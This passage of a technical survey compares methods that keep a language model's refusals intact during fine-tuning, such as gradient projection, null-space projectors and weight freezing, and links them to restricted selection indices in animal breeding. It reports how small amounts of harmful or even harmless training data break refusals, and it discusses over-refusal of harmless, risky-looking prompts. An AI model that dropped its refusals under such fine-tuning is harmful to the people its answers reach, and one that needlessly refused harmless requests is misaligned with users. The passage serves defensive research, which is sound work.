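The sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Yi and colleagues argue that the usual loss teaches the model only the tokens of one refusal, whereas the KL loss uses all the probabilities the original model predicts. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the usual one. The usual loss needed at least 100 examples to come close.

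However, fine-tuning starts from the original model, where the KL loss is at its minimum and its gradient g is zero. This makes t·g zero, so the test detects no conflict, and adding ρg changes nothing. The first step is therefore the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and SafeGrad can only affect training once the model has started to drift.

In the two-weight example, let the drift loss be ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero at the starting point (1, 1). The first step moves the weights the full distance to (1.2, 1.1) and raises w₁ + w₂ from 2 to 2.3. At the second step, the drift gradient is (0.3, 0.3), which conflicts with the task gradient (−1, −0.5). After projection and the added safety gradient, w₁ + w₂ falls to 2.24. Further steps bring it back towards 2, and the task loss eventually falls to zero as well.

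With the KL loss, SafeGrad pulls the model back more strongly as it drifts, rather than blocking drift altogether. For small drifts, the KL gradient is approximately Fd, where d is the total change in the weights since the start of fine-tuning and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the output probabilities. At each step the method protects a single direction, which depends on how the model has already moved. The first step is unprotected because d is zero, but at a low learning rate that step probably does little damage on its own.

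### How well SafeGrad worked

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful prompts with harmful answers. The rest came from SST2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They trained low-rank adapters for ten passes with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and gave 100 safety examples to each method that needed them. They used a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to assess the models' answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

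The SafeGrad paper compares SafeGrad with several other defences. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the training data. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on the safety examples, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. The averages in the table cover five proportions of harmful data.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
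| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 94.1% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 93.7% |

SafeInstr did slightly better with a 5% harmful share, but SafeGrad hardly got worse as that share grew. Its average harmful score was also low on Llama-3-8B (2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%). With GSM8K maths problems as the task, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 3.8% and an accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 60.0% accuracy for plain fine-tuning. It used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, partly because it also has to run the original model.

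It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with the usual safety loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. The gap between SafeInstr and the first version of SafeGrad may not come from projection alone. Both use the same kind of loss, but safety examples make up only one in eleven of SafeInstr's training examples, while SafeGrad gives the safety gradient full weight at every step. A fair test would keep the KL loss and its weight but switch off the projection, and the paper's main ablations don't include that test.

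A small amount of safety training can restore refusals by itself. Guo and colleagues broke refusals by training on 100 Alpaca examples, then brought the harmful score back to 0% with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The evaluation also favours the method. The harmful training examples, safety examples and test prompts all come from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, so the test prompts resemble the protected safety examples. Yi and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy, but neither measure would show whether the model had begun refusing harmless questions.

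### What a conflict test can do for harmless data

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the task and safety gradients for different mixtures of data.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Even when all the data is harmful, the projection shortens the task gradient by only about 1%, which helps explain why SafeGrad reduces accuracy so little. On harmless data the average cosine is slightly positive, so on average the projection has nothing to remove. Yet Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can seriously weaken refusals.

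The gradients may conflict at individual steps even if their average cosine is near zero. A gradient computed from ten examples is noisy, and its cosine with the other gradient could be negative about half the time. A one-sided test would then remove the harmful parts and keep the helpful ones, which should lower the safety loss over many steps. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products at a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. To avoid favouring either objective, its method picks one of the two gradients at random and corrects only that one, which makes it a poor way to hold safety fixed. If it corrects the safety gradient in the two-weight example and adds the task gradient, the safety loss rises to 0.819, more than with no correction.

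In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that task and safety gradients often conflict. Their method, SPF, removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace, a small set of directions that contains most of the safety gradients. They report that SPF preserves task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety, even with adversarial data. They also derive a bound on how far safety can drift. They estimate the main safety direction from a single example, which is possible if different refusals push the weights in almost the same direction, as *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also reports.

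But removing conflict probably won't be enough to protect safety when the data is harmless, since even the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety badly damaged it in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Choosing those examples helped most on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had first been given 256 extra safety examples, but the harmful score was still 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. This is compatible with the first-order formula, because a step at right angles to the average safety gradient can still weaken individual refusals, and the curvature terms that the formula ignores can add up over many steps.

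SafeGrad may still help with harmless data because of its KL loss. The cosines in the table probably come from the usual safety loss, since the paper presents them before introducing the KL loss. With the KL loss, a conflict arises whenever the next task step would move the model's answers to the safety prompts further from its original answers, even if the data is harmless. This is speculation, though, because Yi and colleagues report harmful scores only for training data that is at least 5% harmful.

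### Blocking one direction or both

GEM, PCGrad and SafeGrad apply the one-sided "no worsening" condition from the first section, while orthogonal gradient descent applies the two-sided "no change" condition.

The KL loss makes this difference smaller because it rises whether the model refuses more or less than the original did. Even a one-sided limit on the loss therefore works against change in either direction, at least on the prompts in the safety set.

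Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of rule in safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful prompts and to answer harmless ones, including some that look risky. The gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to those for refusing the risky-looking prompts than to those for answering them, so learning to refuse harmful prompts could also teach the model to refuse risky-looking ones. To separate learning to refuse from learning to answer, they removed the refusal directions from the gradients for answering risky-looking prompts. The table gives the share of risky-looking prompts that the model answered, averaged over five test sets.

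| Method | Answered |
| --- | --- |
| No projection | 85.5% |
| PCGrad (only when gradients conflict) | 85.2% |
| Always remove the average refusal gradient | 86.2% |
| Always remove ten main refusal directions | 87.4% |

All four models refused harmful prompts about equally well. Chen and colleagues explain PCGrad's failure by noting that the two kinds of gradient can be linked without having a negative cosine. The differences are small, however. When Chen and colleagues repeated other methods with five random seeds, results on a single test set had a standard deviation of up to one point.

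### Protecting capabilities during safety training

Sun and colleagues' method, OGPSA, instead protects a model's general capabilities while training it to be safer, because safety training often harms them. It computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones, builds an orthonormal basis from the two with Gram-Schmidt, and removes both directions from every safety gradient. This restriction is two-sided, so it also discards the part of a safety update that would have improved the protected capabilities.

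The protected gradients change as the weights move, so OGPSA recomputes the basis every K steps. Sun and colleagues set K to 30 for ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and to 5 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They used 10,000 safety examples. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both stages. Higher is better for every score.

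| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Refusing harmful prompts (XSTest) | 65.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Refusing toxic prompts (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

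The projection prevented almost all of the loss in instruction following and reduced safety only slightly, but it did not help general knowledge. Safety fell more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the projection, that model scored 57.7 on instruction following instead of 43.3, but it refused only 45.8% of toxic prompts instead of 59.4%.

Sun and colleagues summarise ten tests in an "average gain", which OGPSA raised from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This is the average of the percentage changes from each starting score, so a small improvement on a test with a very low starting score can raise it a lot. SimpleQA, where the Qwen model went from 0.5% to 3.0% correct, accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen. If SimpleQA were excluded, OGPSA would lower the average gain on Llama. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

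The choice of protected gradients affected the results, but not always as expected. With DPO, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.9, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2. But in ordinary fine-tuning, a reference set of only maths problems raised the score from 0.8 to 3.4, almost as much as the usual set did. Examples of one capability can evidently protect others too, which is useful but makes it hard to predict what a given set will protect.

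Factual accuracy improved only when the basis was recomputed during training. With DPO, the SimpleQA score was 3.4 when the basis was recomputed every five steps and 2.9 when it was recomputed every ten. Computing the basis only once gave 1.5, about the same as the 1.6 without projection. Ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, and computing the extra gradients raised this to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes.

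## How do null-space and subspace methods protect the answers to harmful prompts?

Gradient projection protects a single quantity, the safety loss, and is accurate only for small steps. Null-space methods instead protect a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. If every layer's outputs on a prompt stay the same, so does the model's response, however far training moves the weights. Other methods in this family restrict, for example, the directions an update may take or a chosen set of weights.

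### The condition on a layer

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers. For each token, a linear layer receives a vector x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on the result. Suppose a developer runs the safety reference set through the model and collects the inputs to one layer in a matrix X, with one column per token. The layer's outputs are then WX. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the weights, the outputs become

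(W + ΔW)X = WX + ΔW·X

The layer's outputs on the inputs in X are unchanged exactly when ΔW·X = 0, meaning every row of ΔW is at right angles to every column of X. This holds for updates of any size because the layer is linear.

The condition assumes that the layer still receives the same inputs. This is true if every matrix that training changes meets its own version of the condition. The first layer's outputs then stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the final probabilities.

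The guarantee covers only the tokens in X. If X comes from prompts without answers, the guarantee covers the probabilities for the first token of the answer but not for later ones. Including refusals in the reference set extends the guarantee to the tokens of those refusals.

### Building the projector

X can have tens of thousands of columns, so the methods work with the smaller matrix C = XX′. C is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, without subtracting the means or dividing by the number of tokens. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that X and C have the same null space. If r is one row of an update, the squared changes it causes in the outputs sum to rCr′. If rC is zero, this sum is zero, so every change is zero.

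An eigenvector of C is a direction that C only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. The summed squared change in output from a unit update along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. If a layer has three inputs and C has eigenvalues 100, 4 and 0.01, that change is 100 for an update along the first eigenvector, 4 along the second and 0.01 along the third.

To build the projector, a developer keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold, makes them the columns of a matrix Q, and computes P = QQ′. The developer then replaces the update ΔW with ΔW·P. The table shows this calculation for an update with components (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) along the three eigenvectors.

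| Threshold | Remaining update | Summed squared change in output | Squared length kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No projection | (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) | 2.006 | 100% |
| 5 | (0, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.006 | 99% |
| 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0.006 | 71% |
| Exactly zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% |

An exact null space would leave nothing to train here, and the same can happen in a real model. Many layers of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of only ten tokens each give 5,200 columns. Unless many of those columns are copies or combinations of others, no eigenvalue is exactly zero. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) therefore keep every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.0005.

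With a threshold, the size of the update matters again. An update of length 20 along the third eigenvector changes the summed squared output by 4, as much as a unit update along the second. The amount of reference data also matters, because C is a sum over tokens. Doubling the number of prompts roughly doubles its eigenvalues, so a fixed threshold leaves fewer directions free.

The projector also filters the layer's inputs, because (ΔW·P)x equals ΔW(Px). The update acts only on the part of an input that lies in directions almost absent from the reference prompts. It therefore changes the layer's output little for a new harmful prompt whose inputs resemble the reference inputs, but it also can't use features that the task shares with harmful prompts.

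### Earlier methods: Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) corrects a low-rank adapter by projecting its weights in selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace". The method finds this subspace by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the aligned chat version, which gives the directions in which alignment moved the model. It keeps the part of the adapter's update that lies in those directions and discards the rest.

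However, a projection keeps movement both towards and away from the aligned state. Suppose alignment had brought the two-weight model from (1.5, 1.5) to (1, 1). Projecting the task update (0.2, 0.1) onto that line gives (0.15, 0.15), which moves the model back towards its unaligned state. The safety loss rises to 0.845, the same value as without the projection. The difference between the checkpoints also includes everything else the chat model learned, such as how to follow instructions.

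Safe LoRA has still worked well in some tests. Hsu and colleagues report that it kept safety close to the original level even when all the training data was malicious. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K maths problems and measured the average success rate of four kinds of attack: direct harmful requests and requests reworded by three jailbreak methods. Safe LoRA lowered this rate from 25.9% with a plain adapter to 8.3%, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 31.1%.

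Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, object that Safe LoRA is sensitive to its settings and needs the base checkpoint. Like Safe LoRA, *CSULoRA* (2026) compares checkpoints, but it shrinks the parts of an update outside the aligned subspace instead of deleting them.

Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe responses. After ordinary adapter training, the same classifiers lost more than ten points of accuracy in every layer. SaLoRA is meant to prevent this shift in activations, and it needs only about 300 such pairs. It computes the layer's original outputs WX on these pairs and finds their main directions by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size. It then multiplies the adapter's output by I − UU′, where the columns of U are these directions,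 so the adapter can't change the layer's output along them.

SaLoRA therefore holds part of a layer's output fixed for every input, whereas a null-space projector holds the whole output fixed for certain inputs. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SaLoRA protected 32 directions. In a Llama-2-7B layer with 4,096 outputs, fine-tuning could still change the layer's response to a harmful prompt in the other 4,064 directions.

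This may be why other researchers have had little success with SaLoRA. Li and colleagues report that it consistently preserves safety better than other adapter methods, but in Kim and colleagues' tests it was less safe than a plain adapter in nine of eleven comparisons. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on GSM8K, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time with SaLoRA and 25.9% with a plain adapter.

### GuardSpace

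Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine a null-space projector with a different starting point for the adapter. Their method, GuardSpace, prepares each layer as follows:

1. Run harmful prompts through the aligned model, collect the layer's inputs X and compute C = XX′.
2. Split WC into components by singular value decomposition, then multiply by C⁻¹ to recover W as a sum of components. Those with the smallest singular values contribute least to the outputs on harmful prompts.
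3. Build the starting adapter B₀A₀ from the 128 smallest components.
4. Compute the projector P from the eigenvectors of C, and freeze W − B₀A₀P.

During training, the layer uses the weights W − B₀A₀P + BAP, where only A and B can change. These equal W at the start, so the model initially behaves as before. The total change is always (BA − B₀A₀)P. Because P is part of the layer, this restriction also holds with Adam, which can undo a projection applied only to the gradient.

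In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 520 harmful prompts to choose the starting components and another 520 to build the projector. They trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. With GSM8K as the task, a plain adapter raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score from 2.4% to 56.0%, while Safe LoRA ended at 36.0% and GuardSpace at 3.6%. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the plain adapter ended at 30.0%, Safe LoRA at 10.4% and GuardSpace at 3.2%. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the scores were 50.0% for the plain adapter, 6.0% for Safe LoRA and 2.8% for GuardSpace.

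The next table separates the two parts of the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Starting adapter | Projector | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Smallest components | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Smallest components | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Almost all the protection comes from the projector. It is less clear that the new starting point improves accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data, the plain adapter's accuracy moved between 22.4% and 27.2% with no consistent trend, so differences of a few points may be chance.

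The projector also helped when the training data was harmless, with a harmful score of 8.8% for a plain adapter and 2.8% for GuardSpace. At the other extreme, with 20% harmful data, the scores were 60.0% and 2.4%.

The harmful score was 24.8% when the projector was built from 120 prompts, but between 4% and 6% when it was built from more than 220. The test prompts were new to the model, so the protection evidently extends beyond the prompts used to build the projector. It varied only mildly when Zhang and colleagues used other collections of harmful prompts to build the projector.

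### When the inputs drift

Peng and colleagues argue that restricting weights is not enough, because a layer's output can also change when its inputs change. If h₀ is the original input and Δh the change in it, the change in Wh is approximately

W₀Δh + ΔW·h₀

A null-space projector removes the second term. The first remains if training changes an earlier layer that has no projector of its own.

CWAC (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints) projects updates to only one matrix in each chosen layer, the output matrix of the feed-forward block. The other matrices can change freely, and so can the inputs to the protected one. This is meant to leave more room for learning the task.

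To limit the drift, CWAC adds a penalty on changes in internal features. Peng and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then pick the 100 features most closely tied to refusing harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, the penalty grows with the squared change in those features on harmful prompts. A large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty, so this part of CWAC is not a restriction.

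The default experiments used 5,000 harmless examples per task and full fine-tuning rather than adapters. The table gives harmful scores averaged over three tasks: classifying film reviews, classifying news and solving GSM8K problems.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Projector only | Feature penalty only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
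| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

(For Llama-2-7B with the projector only, the paper prints an average of 17.8%, but its three scores average 14.5%.)

The projector provides most of the protection here too, although it covers only one matrix per layer. Adding the penalty helped on three models, but on Mistral-7B the projector alone was safer, which does not fit the argument that both constraints are necessary. Average task accuracy with both constraints was 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than with plain fine-tuning.

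CWAC's harmful score rose from about 35% at the lowest learning rate to 68% at 0.0001. An exact null-space condition on every trained matrix would prevent this rise at any learning rate, so it suggests that much of the remaining harm comes through the unprotected matrices. The optimiser may also contribute, because CWAC projects the gradient but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales it.

These figures are hard to compare with those for other methods because baseline results differ between papers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat after plain fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues report a GSM8K accuracy of 70.8%, and Kim and colleagues report 41.2%.

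### Changing the basis before freezing

Some methods freeze the weights that matter most for safety and train the rest. Kim and colleagues argue that this works poorly because safety depends on combinations of weights. In the two-weight example, the safety loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. The table shows where training ends if it continues until the task loss reaches zero.

| Frozen | Final weights | Safety loss |
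| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1.4, 1.2) | 1.28 |
| w₁ | (1, 2) | 2.00 |
| w₁ + w₂ | (2, 0) | 0.50 |

Freezing w₁ makes the result worse than freezing nothing, because w₂ moves further to compensate. Freezing the sum of the two weights instead keeps the safety loss at its starting value, and the model still learns the task by changing their difference.

Something similar may happen in real models. Kim and colleagues tested SN-Tune, which freezes neurons (individual units in the network) that matter for safety. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on maths, attacks succeeded 54.4% of the time with SN-Tune, compared with 9.3% with full fine-tuning.

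Their own method, WSR-Tune, looks for better combinations of weights to freeze. It collects a layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals and computes the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, as a null-space method does. But it keeps all the eigenvectors, as the columns of a matrix U, and rewrites the weights W as WU, so that each entry is a combination of the original weights. WSR-Tune then measures how sensitive the safety loss is to each entry, freezes the 10% it is most sensitive to in each layer, and trains the rest.

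WSR-Tune allows updates that a null-space projector would block. A direction with a large eigenvalue carries much of the layer's input on harmful prompts, but the safety loss may hardly depend on some of the weights along it. WSR-Tune can train those weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer's outputs stay the same.

In a first test, Kim and colleagues used a version of Llama-2-7B that had received safety training. After further training, attacks succeeded 53.84% of the time with nothing frozen, 33.95% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen and 14.67% with 10% frozen in the new basis. Even freezing half of the ordinary weights left the rate at 18.43%. They give no task accuracy for this test, so it does not show whether the safer models were less accurate.

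They do report accuracy in a second test, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the new basis made much less difference.

| Setting | Successful attacks | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing frozen | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Most important ordinary weights frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Most important weights frozen in the new basis | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing the important weights. Changing the basis lowered the attack rate by another 2.3 points but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

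They also repeated WSR-Tune after reordering each layer's outputs and flipping some of their signs, which gives an idea of how much of this could be chance. These changes only relabel the weights, so in exact arithmetic the method would freeze the same weights and learn the same model. Yet the attack rate rose from 6.9% to 8.4%, and accuracy rose from 39.0% to 40.0%. The advantage of the new basis in the second test is therefore not much larger than the variation between equivalent runs.

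The gains also vary between models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, WSR-Tune reduced the attack success rate from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the attack success rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 9.3% to 5.6%, and accuracy on the MATH test rose from 12.1% to 13.7%. But on that model, a plain low-rank adapter had an attack success rate almost as low, at 5.8%, and reached 25.3% on MATH.

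### Protecting capabilities during safety training

NSPO, a method from Niu and colleagues, uses a null-space projector to protect general capabilities while making a model safer, as OGPSA does with gradients. It collects each layer's inputs on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, with a judge model rewarding safe answers. The projector removes the parts of each update that would change the layer's outputs on those examples.

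On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO reduced successful attacks from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.7% to 82.0%. NSPO reduced capability more on Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose score for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

Niu and colleagues also varied how strict the projector was. Building it from more examples, or lowering the threshold, preserved capabilities better but made the safety training less effective. Without the projector, the model became safe but lost general ability. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented that loss but severely weakened the safety gains.

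### What each method holds fixed

| Method | Calculated from | Held fixed | Free to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe LoRA | Base and aligned checkpoints | Weights outside the directions of alignment, in selected layers | Weights along those directions, forwards or backwards |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with refusals | The main directions of a layer's output, for any given input | All other directions of the output |
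| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | A layer's whole output on those inputs | Outputs on inputs that differ from them |
| CWAC | Inputs to one matrix per chosen layer, and 100 features | That matrix's output, if its inputs stay the same | The other matrices, subject to a penalty |
| WSR-Tune | Layer inputs and safety gradients | 10% of the weights in a new basis | The other 90%, even if they affect refusals |
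| NSPO | Layer inputs on general tasks | A layer's output on those tasks | Answers to harmful prompts |

Safe LoRA needs no harmful prompts, but many developers can't use it because they have only the chat version of a model. The other methods that protect safety need harmful prompts and access to the model's internal activations. A company has these for its own models, but its customers usually don't.

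Holding a layer's outputs fixed comes closest to the strict "no change" condition from the first section, because the constraint applies to each reference prompt separately. If the original model complied with some harmful reference prompts, the method preserves those unsafe answers too. GuardSpace's reference set contains only harmful prompts, so the model may still refuse harmless ones needlessly, and Zhang and colleagues report no test for this.

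## Is a projected training step the same mathematics as a restricted index?

A projected training step and a restricted index are algebraically the same. Both minimise a quadratic function under a linear condition, and a single formula covers both. But the numbers in the formula mean different things in the two fields, which limits how much a developer can learn about fine-tuning from breeding. Each method is well known, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

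### How traits and behaviours respond

Let x be any measurable property of a model, such as the probability that it refuses a certain prompt. A small update d changes x by about ∇x·d, where ∇x is the gradient of x with respect to the weights. In plain gradient descent, d is −ηt, with t the task gradient and η the learning rate. If U stands for performance, meaning the negative of the task loss, then

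change in x = η ∇x·∇U

This inner product can be called the neural tangent covariance of x and U. It resembles a covariance because, if we made many copies of the model and added small, independent random noise to every weight in each copy, the covariance between x and U across the copies would be approximately ∇x·∇U times the variance of the noise.

The two-weight model from the first section shows how this works for several properties at once. Its task loss depends only on a = 2w₁ + w₂ and its safety loss only on c = w₁ + w₂. The gradients of a and c are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so their neural tangent variances and covariance form the matrix

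K = [5, 3; 3, 2]

At the starting point, performance rises by 1 for each unit of a and doesn't depend on c, so the slopes are β = (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the two properties by 0.1Kβ = (0.5, 0.3), so c rises by 0.3 even though its slope is zero.

Breeders have the same equation for traits. It follows from the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next:

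change in average z = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz)

An individual's relative fitness, f, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is its offspring's average z minus its own. If a breeder keeps a tenth of the pigs and lets them breed equally, f is 10 for those pigs and 0 for the rest. The covariance is then the kept pigs' average z minus the herd's average z. When z is a breeding value and inheritance is additive, the second term is zero on average.

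If breeding values rise in a straight line with the measurements, the response in all traits is

R = GP⁻¹S = Gβ

as LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* explains. S lists how far the selected parents' measurements differ from the average, and β = P⁻¹S is the selection gradient, the effect of each trait on fitness with the other traits held constant. For selection on an index, β equals ib/σ, which gives the response formula iGb/σ from the second section. The genetic covariance matrix G does for traits what K does for a model's behaviours.

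LibreTexts illustrates the equation with Darwin's finches. Only 15% of the 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976 survived to 1977. Heavier birds with deeper bills survived more often, while the selection gradient for bill length was slightly negative (−0.144). Yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation, because bill length was genetically correlated with weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.9).

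The general likeness between selection and training is not a new observation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Adam as versions of one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In this equation, f is the slope of performance, b covers momentum and similar effects, and ξ is random noise. The matrix M stretches or shrinks the step in different directions. It is the covariance matrix of the traits in an evolving population, and in a training algorithm it is the preconditioner, which rescales the gradient before the weights change.

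Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that this law only classifies algorithms and can't show whether an algorithm faithfully simulates evolution. His derivation starts from an asexual population. He proves that stochastic gradient descent and several related methods exactly simulate evolution if they include a particular kind of random noise, and that Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. Neither Frank nor Grimmer compares restricted indices with projected fine-tuning.

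### The two projections side by side

The breeder in the second section wanted the index with the smallest error among those that leave certain traits unchanged. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, that means minimising

½b′Pb − b′Gw subject to D′b = 0

where w now stands for the economic weights. A developer who wants the best training step under a restriction can minimise

(1/2η) d′M⁻¹d + t′d subject to g′d = 0

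The second term, t′d, is the expected change in the task loss. The first is a charge for moving far, with distance measured according to the preconditioner M. The condition keeps the protected behaviour, which has gradient g, unchanged to first order. Solving both problems with Lagrange multipliers gives

b_R = P⁻¹[Gw − D(D′P⁻¹D)⁻¹D′P⁻¹Gw]

d = −ηM[t − g(g′Mt)/(g′Mg)]

The formulas match term by term.

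| Part of the formula | Restricted index | Projected training step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers to choose | Index weights, b | Weight update, d |
| Direction of improvement | Covariances with merit, Gw | Task gradient reversed, −t |
| Rescaling matrix | P⁻¹ | ηM |
| What must not change | Restricted traits, with covariances D | Protected behaviour, with gradient g |

If we put the pig numbers into the training formula, with ηM = P⁻¹, −t = (0.4, 0.2) and g = (0.2, 0.4), we get d = (0.316, −0.158), which is exactly the restricted index for growth and backfat.

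A projected step, like a restricted index, implies a weight on whatever is held fixed. The restricted pig index was the same as an ordinary index with an economic weight of −0.658 on backfat. In the two-weight model, an ordinary step that gives c a weight of −1.5 produces the same update as projection, (0.05, −0.05). A developer who projects therefore gives safety a weight at that step without choosing its value.

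When M is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary projection described in the third section. Otherwise, M determines which weights change to satisfy the restriction. Suppose a model has three weights, g is (1, 1, 1), and the task calls for raising only the first weight. With no rescaling, the permitted step is proportional to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), so the other two weights fall equally to offset the rise in the first. If M shrinks movement in the third weight tenfold, the step becomes (0.52, −0.48, −0.05), and almost all of the offset comes from the second weight. P⁻¹ has the same role in an index with three or more traits.

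The shared formula is weak evidence of a deeper connection between the two methods, because any quadratic problem with linear conditions has a solution of this form. But because the algebra is the same, we can compare the mistakes breeders make with it to those developers make, and one of the breeders' mistakes is common in fine-tuning.

### Projecting before the optimiser acts

In both formulas, the rescaling matrix also appears inside the brackets, where it determines how much to subtract. Leaving it out of that calculation breaks the restriction, as happens when a developer projects the gradient in the ordinary way and then passes it to Adam, which rescales it.

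In the third section's example, the protected gradient g was (1, 2) and the projected task gradient was (2, −1). If the task gradient was (1, −3) before projection, projecting it doesn't change the signs of its entries. Adam's first step depends only on those signs, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the update is (−0.1, 0.1) with or without the projection. The table compares this with two correct methods.

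| Procedure | Update | First-order change in task loss | First-order change in safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam alone | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Project the gradient, then Adam | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Adam, then project the update | (−0.12, 0.06) | −0.30 | 0 |
| The formula above, with Adam's M | (−0.143, 0.071) | −0.36 | 0 |

A pig breeder could make the same mistake by removing the part of Gw that lies along D before multiplying by P⁻¹. The index weights would then be in the ratio 1 to −0.70 instead of 1 to −0.5. Per unit of selection intensity, growth would rise by 0.253 instead of 0.308, and backfat would fall by 0.076 instead of staying the same.

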